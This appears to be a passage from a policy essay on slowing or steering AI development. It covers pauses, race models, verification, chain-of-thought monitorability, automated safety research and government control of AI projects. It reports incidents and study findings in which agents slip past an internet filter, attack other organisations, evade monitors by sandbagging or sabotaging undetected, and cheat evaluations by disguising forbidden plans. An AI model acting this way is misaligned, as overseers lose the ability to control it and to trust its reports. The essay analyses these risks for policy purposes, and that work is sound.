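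Bostrom also considers a version in which nobody knows the starting risk and researchers test the system as they improve it. A system with an 80 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe would fail four tests out of five. Systems with risks of 10 and 20 per cent would both pass most tests, so researchers could not distinguish them from a few good results. The best policy is then to launch sooner if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing. He stresses that tests are useful only if the people in charge will act on the results. Competent decision-makers would therefore gain more from the same pause than those who had already fixed the release date.

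Christiano and Bostrom both want people to be able to stop once AI is powerful. They disagree about whether the world can hurry towards that point and still be able to stop. Bostrom treats the launch as a single event for simplicity. In a software-driven takeoff, a developer might already be using the new system throughout its own research, and the system could do serious harm there before any public release. Bostrom's late pause would then have to cover internal use as well. He warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good, and a late pause could easily be badly implemented without tested security and some agreement between rivals.

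MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the opposite possibility, that starting the acceleration earlier would lower its peak. If a developer's computing power triples each year, a takeoff that begins two years sooner begins with a ninth of the computing power. There would be fewer automated researchers and fewer experiments, so progress might speed up more gradually and give institutions longer to react. A later takeoff can therefore be a faster one. But starting earlier gives up two years of preparation for an uncertain reduction in speed, and nobody could undo the decision if the estimate proved wrong. If r is well above 1, even a small automated workforce could soon become a large one.

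### Rivals and spare chips

The same concern about chips applies to a simple ban on large training runs. If companies keep buying chips during a two-year ban and triple their computing power each year, the first run afterwards could use nine times the computing power of the last run before it. Capabilities might then jump further in one step than they would have in several. Limits that rise gradually would avoid much of this problem, and Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider capping how far capabilities may increase in a given period. A treaty could also restrict chip production, but that would affect many people who have nothing to do with dangerous research.

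Most of the argument over pacing is about rivals. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports Amodei's view that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead. Google introduced four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader who knows a rival has drawn closer takes fewer precautions, so a careful company's delay could make the rest of the race more dangerous.

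Häggström's side calls its position SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". Its supporters want individual companies to stop regardless of what their rivals do, and to use the decision to draw attention to the danger. In the earlier example of five careless developers, the total risk would fall by 7 percentage points if one withdrew. That reduction is worthwhile unless the company that withdraws would have helped protect the world from the other four, and much of the disagreement is about whether it would have.

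People who reject an American slowdown usually cite China. Amodei opposes a general pause partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build the most powerful AI first. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips and protect American models from theft while the United States slows down. Fist and colleagues also favour extending the American lead to gain time. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), thinks the lead is large enough to manage this risk and asks Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that included everyone.

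Trying to extend the lead may make an agreement harder to reach. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes China's *Global Times*, which called Amodei's proposal an attempt to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony". President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that America needed to win. But two weeks after the proposal, the two countries agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. This is far less than a slowdown, but it gives officials a starting point for discussing a limit.

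Government powers to slow research could also cause harm. Chan and colleagues warn that a government might use a badly designed rule to slow every company except its favourite. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of an AI video company, similarly objected that Amodei's essay discussed aligning AI at length but never addressed how to align the officials who would have the power to shut it down. His company may have a commercial interest in lighter rules, as Anthropic may have in rules that smaller firms can't easily follow. Neither interest shows who is right, but published thresholds that apply to every developer would at least leave officials less room for favouritism.

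### Checking that everyone has slowed down

A company can't sensibly hold back for long unless it can tell whether its rivals have slowed down too. In its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic called for the means to slow or pause AI development. According to Finance.ua's *Anthropic призвала к глобальной паузе в развитии ИИ*, Anthropic's conditions are that leading developers in different countries stop on equal terms and that each can confirm the others have stopped.

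A limit on very large training runs is much easier to verify from outside than a waiting period on the use of a new model. A very large run requires many chips and a great deal of electricity, so inspectors could look for it at data centres. To verify a waiting period, they would need reliable records of which model the company used and for what, since the same chips can serve customers and run research experiments. Someone would also have to judge whether a particular project was exempt safety research. This could be difficult because some research, such as a better method for training obedient agents, might make AI both safer and more capable.

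Embedded evaluators could check some of this, and Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside some banks. Mowshowitz thinks the promise of employee-like access has been weakened because companies also want to protect their intellectual property. Anthropic, for example, redacted parts of METR's published assessment. A confidential report to a government could include more of the evidence, but it would not reassure a rival in another country unless that rival trusted the inspectors or had some of its own.

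Fist and colleagues recommend developing verification technology now. Chan and colleagues add that governments should prepare ways to pause particular automated research projects at a data centre, in cooperation with its operator, which would be much less disruptive than shutting down the whole site. Such tools would be useful even to governments that currently oppose a slowdown, because they may change their minds when there is little time left to build them.

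### The pauses of 2026

On 24 February, version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing risks from its models, removed a pledge to stop development if safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change made some sense, since a pause by one of several equal rivals may achieve little. But it also removed the obligation to pause when commercial pressure was likely to be strongest.

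The first major pauses came after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the critical risk level for cyberattacks. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stronger controls. On 18 August, it announced a two-week pause, already begun, in some of the training meant to prepare its latest models for release. This was reinforcement learning, in which models practise tasks and learn from rewards. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI began releasing Astra to selected customers six days later.

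OpenAI's leaders made these decisions themselves, on evidence from their own systems. The company tightened its controls in the meantime, but another failure soon followed. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a filter meant to limit its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported. OpenAI stopped that run, and by 25 September it had said it would also pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools, which it defined broadly.

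The Associated Press connected this second pause with earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites, so outsiders can't be sure which evidence most influenced the decision. OpenAI gave no date for resuming, but said it would not resume until it was confident that it had additional safeguards. That condition is better than an arbitrary two-week pause if the company says what would make it confident. Otherwise, the people who want to resume training also decide whether they feel ready.

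A few days later, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions in internal tests. But withholding a model from customers doesn't necessarily slow a takeoff, since the developer could still use it to build the next one. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports Elon Musk's view that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could choose not to release what they developed.

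Anthropic's first pause of the year was narrower. Its models had breached three outside organisations during badly configured security tests, and on 31 August it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Models practise tasks in these environments. The pause gave staff time to repair the risky ones while less dangerous research continued. This is a sensible use of a short delay because the fault is known and someone can check the repair.

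The November delay was different because no incident had prompted it. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Anthropic moved the start of its next model's pre-training, the first and longest stage of a training run, from November to January. The delay is at least six weeks, and the company promised to extend it if security and safety had not improved enough by then. Staff who moved to security and monitoring found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in internal systems. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models and delayed full internal use of one, which bears more directly on the speed of its research.

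The repairs are the clearest benefit any company has reported from a pause. Their number is weak evidence of how much safer Anthropic became, since 18,000 minor faults might matter less than one serious fault that remained. The company might also have repaired many of them without a delay if it had moved the same staff earlier.

When Anthropic called for a way to slow down in June, the AI researcher Gary Marcus said the company wanted people to discuss an option it didn't plan to take, and connected the call with its coming stock market listing, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down*. Anthropic did go public in November, but it also delayed a training run that month, so Marcus was at least partly wrong. Its shares were up about 8 per cent in early trading on the day Amodei described the delay, so investors evidently didn't panic, though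 one morning's trading proves little about them.

Nine months after dropping its pledge, Anthropic delayed a major training run while rivals were close behind. Amodei wrote that the company would stop altogether if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei doesn't explain how Anthropic would find this out. In January the company must decide whether its progress on security and safety is good enough to begin training. Outsiders could judge that decision much better if Anthropic published beforehand which results would make it wait longer.

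## Can a safer research direction be chosen in time?

A pause gives safety work time to catch up with dangerous capabilities. Developers could also change what they work on so that protective technologies and safer designs arrive first. Bostrom called this differential technological development in a 2002 paper on threats to human survival. He doubted that people could stop a useful technology altogether, but thought they might influence the order in which technologies arrive. In biotechnology, for instance, he wanted to speed up work on vaccines and diagnostic tests and delay work on biological weapons.

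In 2022, the biosecurity researcher Jonas Sandbrink and four co-authors developed the idea into a principle for governments and research funders. One technology can reduce the risk from another by making it safer, defending people against it, or replacing it, as solar power can replace coal. In AI, a method for detecting deception would make models safer, software that repairs security holes would defend against them, and a less dangerous kind of AI could replace them.

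Choosing a safer research direction can work only if more than one path leads to useful AI, people know which path is safer, and someone can move enough effort onto it.

### How early is early enough?

In an online discussion of takeoff speeds, an AI safety researcher argued that differential development is viable only if people know very far in advance which paths to AGI are safe. A gradual takeoff wouldn't remove this requirement. If the takeoff lasts ten years and the safety research takes eleven, the research comes too late, and adding staff can't speed up every part of the research. Persuading others also takes time, which may be months for a new mathematical proof but was decades for plate tectonics.

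Suppose, for example, that a safer design is two years of progress behind the leading one, and funders give it enough resources to advance twice as fast. At the ordinary pace, it catches up in two years, during which the leading design makes another two years' worth of progress. If automated researchers make both designs advance ten times as fast, catching up takes about two and a half months, but the leading design still makes two years' worth of progress in that time. If the leading design becomes dangerous after one more year's worth of progress, the safer one catches up too late in both cases.

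One reply is that companies make many of the relevant choices every few months, so even Chan and colleagues' 17-month acceleration would include several rounds of choices. In each round, the developer could reconsider the model's internal design, its training and what monitors can see. If the safer version of the next model is only one month of progress behind, the same doubling of effort closes the gap after one more month's worth of progress. Sandbrink's team also thought differential development could be useful even late in the spread of a harmful technology.

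Lack of time is therefore a strong argument against replacing the whole approach to AI during a takeoff, and a much weaker one against changing one feature of the next model. But a developer that makes such changes often can also move gradually in a dangerous direction.

### Reasoning that people can read

Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer. This text, called the chain of thought, lets people or other AI systems look for signs of deception and sabotage. Reading it was one of the few ways to reconstruct what OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face, as Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network points out in Kahn (2026), *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*.

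OpenAI built part of GPT-6 Astra with a technique called recurrent depth, which makes some of the model's reasoning unreadable. An ordinary language model passes information through its layers once for each piece of text it produces, then reads that text before producing more. With recurrent depth, a block of layers feeds its output back into itself several times before the model produces any text, so the reasoning in those extra passes is never written down.

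Kahn reports studies in which such models matched ordinary ones with 50 to 90 per cent less computing power. If software efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, the rate at the start of Chan and colleagues' calculation, a developer that gave up the technique would need about 4.5 months of other improvements to make up for losing a 50 per cent saving, and about 15 months for a 90 per cent saving. These figures are rough, because a saving in a study may not carry over to a frontier model. But frontier developers are often only a few months apart, so a company could lose its lead just by refusing the technique.

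Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied to critics that the company had limited its use of the technique to keep Astra's reasoning legible. Even so, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September, acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes carried out sabotage undetected. OpenAI found no sign that the model hid coded reasoning inside innocent-looking text.

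OpenAI's earlier research had been more reassuring. *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* treated this lack of control as a safety advantage. *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* found that reinforcement learning at the scale then in use did not appear to make models meaningfully harder to monitor. Developers therefore can't assume that a safety advantage in one generation will last into the next.

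OpenAI also considers Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's coding tasks, monitors flagged serious misbehaviour about half as often with Astra as with Sol. This is encouraging, but harder to interpret if the monitors relied on the chain of thought. Suppose Sol misbehaved 100 times and the monitors caught 90 cases. If they caught 45 cases with Astra, it might have misbehaved 50 times if the monitors worked equally well, or 100 times if they worked half as well.

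It is unclear how much of the decline comes from recurrent depth. Pachocki expects monitoring to become harder for reasons unrelated to a model's internal design, in which case a ban on the technique would solve only part of the problem. Training also matters, because if an automated grader penalises a model for writing down a plan to cheat, the model may learn to leave out the plan and cheat anyway. OpenAI stated in September that its automated graders do not see the reasoning during training.

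That separation has failed before. OpenAI disclosed that graders had seen the chain of thought in some of the training of recent models. In Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis, which offered evidence that the mistake had not damaged monitoring. The mistake is still a good reason for outsiders to check the training process as well as the stated policy.

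Developers can also use more computing power to make a model's reasoning easier to read. OpenAI found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor. It calls the extra computing power this requires a "monitorability tax". A company can decide to do this within one model generation, without inventing a new kind of AI.

Several experts Kahn interviewed worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, since rivals might use the technique more heavily. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* reports that Pachocki and several colleagues co-wrote a 2025 paper describing readable reasoning as valuable but "fragile". Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard with careful technical specifications. Such a standard could build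 on the many monitoring tests OpenAI has released so that other developers can report their own results. Of the three choices considered here, this one is the easiest to make late, because developers already know how to build the more readable alternative.

### An AI that answers questions but doesn't act

Yoshua Bengio has proposed a larger change because he thinks the main danger comes from agents, which pursue goals in the world and may learn to deceive people who get in the way. In 2025, he and his colleagues described a "Scientist AI" designed to understand the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories that explain the available data, and the other would use those theories to answer questions. Both would track their uncertainty, so the system could give several explanations and their probabilities instead of one confident answer.

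Such a system could help human scientists, including AI safety researchers. It could also act as a guardrail for agents built by other methods. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause serious harm. If the limit were 1 in 10,000 and the estimate were 1 in 500, the guardrail would block the action.

The proposal faces a commercial obstacle because customers want AI that completes tasks, and developers can also use agents to run experiments. It may also be hard to keep the system from becoming an agent. Somebody could repeatedly ask it which action would best achieve a goal and connect its answers to software that carries them out, so people would still need to control how it was used.

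The timing argument applies directly to Scientist AI if it is meant to replace agents entirely. Its developers would have to show that it can match systems that already attract most of the industry's staff and chips. Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop it, which began in 2025 with about $30 million in donations. If AI research were automated in mid-2028, the illustrative date, LawZero would have had about three years from its founding.

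The guardrail is more realistic in a short takeoff, because it doesn't have to compete with agents in the market. It would still have to recognise harmful plans by agents that might be more capable than it is. Even if it works on today's agents, developers would have to retest it on every new generation and be willing to leave an agent switched off if the guardrail could no longer assess it.

### Putting automated researchers to work on safety

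AI labour is much easier to redirect than human labour. A company with the equivalent of a million automated researchers could assign a tenth of them to safety in an afternoon, whereas human researchers would need months or years of training. This could make safety research nearly as fast as capabilities research, provided the AI's work is good.

The best direct evidence comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). The experiment covered ten known faults, including deception, flattery and revealing private information. For each fault, four AI agents first reviewed the scientific literature. Five more, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, proposing training methods, testing them on a small model for about 30 minutes at a time, and sharing the results.

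The agents tried to improve their scores on three to five benchmarks at once. A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the gap between the untrained model and perfection that it closed. The researchers combined the scores with a geometric mean, which is lower when results are uneven. A method that closed 64 per cent of the gap on one of two benchmarks and 16 per cent on the other would score 32 per cent overall, while one that closed 80 per cent on the first and nothing on the second would score zero, although both have an ordinary average of 40 per cent.

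The researchers also kept one benchmark hidden for each fault. The highest-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten faults. The gains persisted when the team tried selected methods on models up to 4.7 times as large, and mostly persisted in simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour. The improvement did not carry over when the agents practised on only one benchmark, which suggests that the variety of tests mattered.

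For comparison, the team asked 28 experienced safety researchers for methods and gave them up to eight hours for each idea. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven faults that the humans worked on, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the comparison favored the AI, because the humans could not test and revise their ideas, and the AI result benefited from luck as the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues accept both points and suggest that AI could find promising methods for people to refine.

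They also tried something closer to what a developer would do in a takeoff. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8, which had not yet received most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, it raised that version's alignment score to 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the model Anthropic released. The result is impressive, but the score covers only the ten faults, and the team didn't test whether the improvement would last through extensive further training.

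The team identified 39 cases of cheating by agents among 1,601 attempts. In most of them, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a better score by chance. In eight cases, an agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the automated reviewer. None of the methods in the main results came from a known case of cheating, but the team warns that an agent more determined to maximise its score might tamper with the tests.

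Two days of quick experiments may also be a poor guide to harder safety problems. Some faults might appear only after an agent has worked for days. If each experiment took three days, running 150 of them five at a time would take 90 days. Chen and colleagues therefore expect that safety research could fall behind capabilities research, where developers usually find out faster whether a change worked.

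Even honest agents could mislead the people who rely on them. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that the final judgement about whether a new model is safe depends on questions that no benchmark settles, such as what test results imply about behaviour in situations nobody can safely test. Training an AI to produce work that people approve of may remove only the mistakes they notice. The agents may also make mistakes that no human would think to check for, such as choosing a file name that reveals the test to the model being tested.

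Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, worry most about combining pieces of evidence that share a weakness. Suppose five safety checks each have a 20 per cent chance of missing a dangerous fault. If the checks are independent, the chance that all five miss it is about 1 in 3,000. If the same AI designed all five and gave them the same blind spot, the chance is still 1 in 5. A company that treated those checks as independent would be far too confident that they would catch the fault.

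Automated researchers are most useful now for repairing faults that people can already measure. Before anyone relies on them to approve the next model, they should have to find faults that a separate team has hidden in a test model. People judging their reports should not treat agreement among a thousand agents as a thousand independent opinions.

### When safety work makes AI more capable

Safety research can make AI safer, but it can also speed up the development of dangerous AI. Christiano and others developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, partly to make AI do what people want. It also helped turn language models into popular products, which attracted more money to the field. Chen and colleagues' method could have similar side effects, since anyone could replace the safety benchmarks with tests of programming or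 research ability.

The objection is stronger against some kinds of safety work than others. A method that brings adequate safeguards forward by six months and dangerous AI by two gains four months, but it does harm if those numbers are reversed. Nobody can measure these effects precisely, but researchers can ask whether a method would interest a company that cared nothing about safety. Such a company would want a more obedient research assistant, but would have much less interest in a test that reveals when a model is deceiving its developer.

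By contrast, keeping a model's reasoning readable can make the model more expensive without making it more capable. This practice is therefore less likely to speed up a takeoff, but competing companies are also less likely to keep it up. Governments and donors should mostly support safety work of this kind, since companies already have commercial reasons to pay for improvements that customers want.

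### Paying for the safer path

Where existing incentives are too weak, Chan and colleagues suggest that governments use tax incentives, allocations of computing power, prizes and advance market commitments, which are promises to buy a product that meets an agreed standard. They cite Korinek and Stiglitz (2026), whose paper *Steering Technological Progress* analyses how to guide innovation to benefit workers. In Korinek and Stiglitz's framework, steering is more valuable when the social safety net is less efficient, because the government then finds it harder to help people who lose out. As labour loses value, the benefits of steering rise at first, but past a critical point the best policy shifts towards redistribution.

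Korinek and Stiglitz are writing about wages, and their argument applies only partly to catastrophe. A government can't compensate anyone for human extinction the way it can compensate a worker for a lost job, so the case for influencing the technology beforehand is stronger for catastrophe, as long as officials can tell which direction is safer.

In an earlier draft of the same work, Korinek and Stiglitz (2021) set out a model in which companies choose the most profitable technology and a tax or subsidy moves them away from it. Small changes from that choice cost very little, but the cost rises faster than the size of the change. For example, if moving one step towards a safer design costs a company $1 million, moving two steps might cost $4 million and ten steps $100 million. A modest subsidy could therefore produce small changes, such as slightly more readable reasoning, but it would not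 persuade a company to abandon agents.

Grants and prizes suit different kinds of research. Grants are best for unproven ideas such as Scientist AI, because researchers need the money before they have results. A prize requires a test that everyone accepts. A government could offer one for the cheapest way to keep a model's reasoning above a set level of readability. But a prize for "solving alignment" would reward whoever produced the most convincing argument, the danger Bowkis and colleagues describe.

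Public money could pay for a great deal of automated safety research. Chen and colleagues' agents cost about $4 an hour each in model fees, so five of them working for 48 hours cost $960, not counting chips and staff. Outside researchers may find it harder to get access to unreleased models, because only the developers can grant it. A government that gives computing power to universities and nonprofits should also negotiate access to those models for them.

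An advance market commitment would help keep models' reasoning readable. Public agencies could promise to buy models that pass specified monitoring tests, so a developer would know before designing its next model that accepting the extra cost of readable reasoning could win contracts. The contracts would have to be worth more than the computing power saved by less readable reasoning. Agencies could often write these terms faster than a legislature could pass a law, though a poor test would reward companies for training models merely to pass it.

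Officials might still choose the wrong technology. In *Distorted Innovation*, Acemoglu (2023) assumes that companies and scientists are best placed to experiment, but that the market can systematically push technology in the wrong direction. On this view, officials should specify the result they want, such as reasoning that an independent monitor can follow, and leave the design to developers. If someone then finds a safe and efficient form of recurrent depth, the rule won't block it.

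Korinek and Stiglitz's draft suggests another approach for when a government can't predict an innovation's effects. The government could commit now to reward or tax the innovation once its effects are clear, since innovators may foresee them better than officials can. This could work for a design that turns out to make models easier to monitor, but it offers no protection against a harm so large that no government is left to collect the tax.

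Subsidising a relatively careful company can also reduce safety. In the model of computing prices in Jensen's *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), subsidising a developer that is much more safety-conscious or productive than its rivals often improves safety, but subsidising one that is only somewhat better can often do harm. The race model of Armstrong and colleagues shows how this could happen. In the earlier example with public capabilities of 1.5 and 1.1, the lead of 0.4 left a 60 per cent risk of disaster. A subsidy that raised the follower to 1.4 would cut the lead to 0.1 and raise the risk to 90 per cent. One that raised it to 2.5 would give it a lead of 1, which would allow it to choose total safety. Government ownership of a project could change the race in the same way. A readability standard that applies to every developer is less likely to change the race like this, because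 all of them would share the burden.

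## Would public control of the projects help?

A government that subsidises AI research leaves the developers in charge, but it could also take some decisions from them by requiring reports, claiming the power to stop a training run, or running a project itself. The lighter forms of control would probably help even under a mediocre government, because they mainly give officials information they now lack. Full government control could help a lot or do great harm, depending on who governs. In 2026 the United States relied mostly on voluntary agreements, apart from one abrupt order that led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models.

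### Seven degrees of control

The table shows what each option would let officials decide, with rough estimates of how soon the United States could use it.

| Option | What officials would decide | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory reporting | What developers have to disclose | Months to pass a law, then days per incident |
| Inspectors inside companies | What outsiders examine and whom they tell | Weeks if the company agrees, otherwise months |
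| Licensing | Whether a developer may train or release a model | A year or more to set up an agency |
| Emergency powers | Whether a project must stop at once | Hours, once a law exists |
| Government-led project | What to build, who works on it and who may use it | Months to years |
| State ownership | Nothing with a small stake, everything with full ownership | Weeks for a small stake, years for full ownership |
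| Multinational project | The same as in a national project, but jointly with other states | Several years |

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill, would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, even if the model was only in internal use. Fist and colleagues add that developers would regularly send the Commerce Department confidential assessments of catastrophic risks from internal use. Chan and colleagues want figures on how companies divide their research spending among staff, experiments and running AI systems, because researchers need them to estimate r.

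If the 72 hours begin when a developer learns of an incident, OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face attack by 23 July, ten days after the attack ended and a week after the victim disclosed it. So a reporting law can stop a company from keeping quiet about an incident, but only once the company has noticed it.

The FRONTIER Act would also let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Another proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, would make companies keep the technical ability to shut down their systems and let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown when an AI system caused certain catastrophes. In a fast takeoff, the power to act before harm occurs is more useful than the power to act afterwards.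 The FRONTIER Act's coverage of internal use also matters because a developer could automate its research without releasing anything. But it is hard to show that a risk is "imminent" while the evidence is still ambiguous.

Licensing avoids this difficulty by making the developer get permission first. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* argues that insurance and lawsuits assume someone can pay for the harm afterwards, which nobody could do after an existential catastrophe. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would pause advanced AI development until the government had set up a new regulator, which Common Dreams describes as a Cabinet-level agency. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau opened a year after Congress created it in July 2010, even though regulators had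 supervised the financial industry for generations. An AI regulator would also have to work out what a safe model looks like.

### Inspectors inside the companies

Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could require companies to admit auditors or supervisors who follow their research from the inside. They mention two American precedents, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the agency that supervises national banks. The nuclear regulator stations at least two resident inspectors at every operating power plant. These inspectors are government employees with free access to the plant, and they move on after at most seven years so that they don't become too close to its staff. They leave running the reactor to the staff and report to a regulator that has engineers to interpret their findings, written standards to compare them with, and the legal power to order a shutdown.

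AI has some inspectors, but they have very little of the backing that nuclear inspectors have. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR. Six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and access to internal tools, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic gave up the right to block METR's publications but can ask it to remove certain kinds of information, such as customer data and details of a model's design. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. These terms are generous for a private arrangement, yet they allowed Anthropic to remove most of the evidence that METR found most informative about the speed of the company's research.

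In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said that six people can't audit a frontier developer and that large banks get whole teams of examiners. He is right that six people will miss a great deal, but more inspectors would only partly solve the problem. Two inspectors can be useful at a nuclear plant because the design rarely changes and everyone has agreed on what counts as a fault. An AI developer's systems may change every few weeks, and experts disagree about which test results should cause alarm.

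Inspectors can still see things that a test of the finished model would miss. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face incident arose well before the point when outsiders usually test a model. Some risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover everywhere a model is running. The argument is sound, though Apollo has an interest in the conclusion because it hopes to do this kind of work.

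Independence is harder to arrange. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold its shares. It named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for Accenture's work and that the two companies already had a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer. Accenture is large enough to survive losing Anthropic as a partner, but the managers responsible for that partnership might be reluctant to put it at risk.

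OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but says the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. A law could set the same terms for every developer, let a public body choose the assessors, and send their full reports to officials who can act on them. Because some assessors already have inside knowledge of the companies, inspections could begin within months of the law passing.

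### The case for a government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that the US government would be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He thought no start-up could handle superintelligence and expected the leading companies to join the national effort, perhaps as contractors like those that build weapons for the Pentagon. He also expected the government to become alarmed in 2026 or 2027, which has held up well. The government had not announced such a project by early December 2026, but his deadline hadn't passed.

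Much of his case was about security. In its June blueprint for federal regulation, OpenAI itself lists government resources that no company can copy, including classified intelligence, secure computing facilities and expertise in biological and nuclear defence. The government can also investigate spies. The FBI charged an OpenAI employee with hiding a recording device in a conference room where executives discussed confidential research, according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*.

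But government networks may not be safe from the AI systems themselves. In an essay for Persuasion, Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI quotes the head of the National Security Agency as saying that Anthropic's Mythos model broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. If that is accurate, a government project would need much better computer security than the government now has.

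A government that controlled the projects could stop work without persuading a board or shareholders. This would be an advantage if investors would otherwise punish a pause. Common Dreams cites reports that Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over a decade, about 80 per cent of it in contracts it can't cancel. However, a state that nationalised the company would probably inherit those contracts, worth more than $400 billion, and treasury officials might press to keep the chips in use.

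A single project would also mean fewer racers, but most of the benefit could disappear if merging made the remaining rivals more hostile. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, with capabilities spread between 0 and 2 and known to everyone, five teams with an enmity of 0.5 have a 45 per cent risk of disaster. If they merged into one national project facing a single foreign rival, the risk would fall to 23 per cent if enmity stayed at 0.5, but only to 42 per cent if enmity rose to 1 because the race was now between states.

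The last argument is about legitimacy. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and objects to leaving it with a few very rich men. Voters can vote out a president but not the head of an AI company. However, a 17-month takeoff could begin and end between two presidential elections.

### What a single project could do to power

In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, examined whether American and allied efforts should merge. It found the effects on racing and security unclear. Pooling chips could lengthen the West's lead and leave more time for caution, but might also convince China to race harder. A government could guard one project more closely, but the project would be a more valuable target for spies. The clearest effect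 was to concentrate power, because rival companies limit one another and a single project would have no domestic competitor. Forethought tentatively concluded that centralising would be a mistake.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how such power could end democratic government. People who seize a state have always needed soldiers and officials to obey them, and some refuse. AI systems could replace them, and developers could make those systems loyal to one leader, either openly or through secret training. A small group could also keep the most capable systems for itself and use them to plan a takeover. The head of a private company could try this too, but without the army that a president already commands.

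A government project could reduce this danger by giving several institutions shared access to the best models and having outside experts look for hidden loyalties. Chan and colleagues suggest requiring government AI to follow the law and buying AI tools that strengthen the checks between branches of government. They also want citizens to have AI systems that can detect and document unlawful uses. Officials would have to put these safeguards in place before the project gave anyone a decisive advantage, since whoever had that advantage could remove them.

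A national project could also lose some of the people who know how to build the technology. Many AI researchers are foreigners, and the order Anthropic received in June barred the company's non-citizen staff from using its newest models. Some citizens would refuse to work on a military project or to wait months for a security clearance. Rivals would also be more likely to see an openly national project as a threat. Chan and colleagues warn that a state might take preemptive action if it expected another to gain a decisive military lead from an intelligence explosion.

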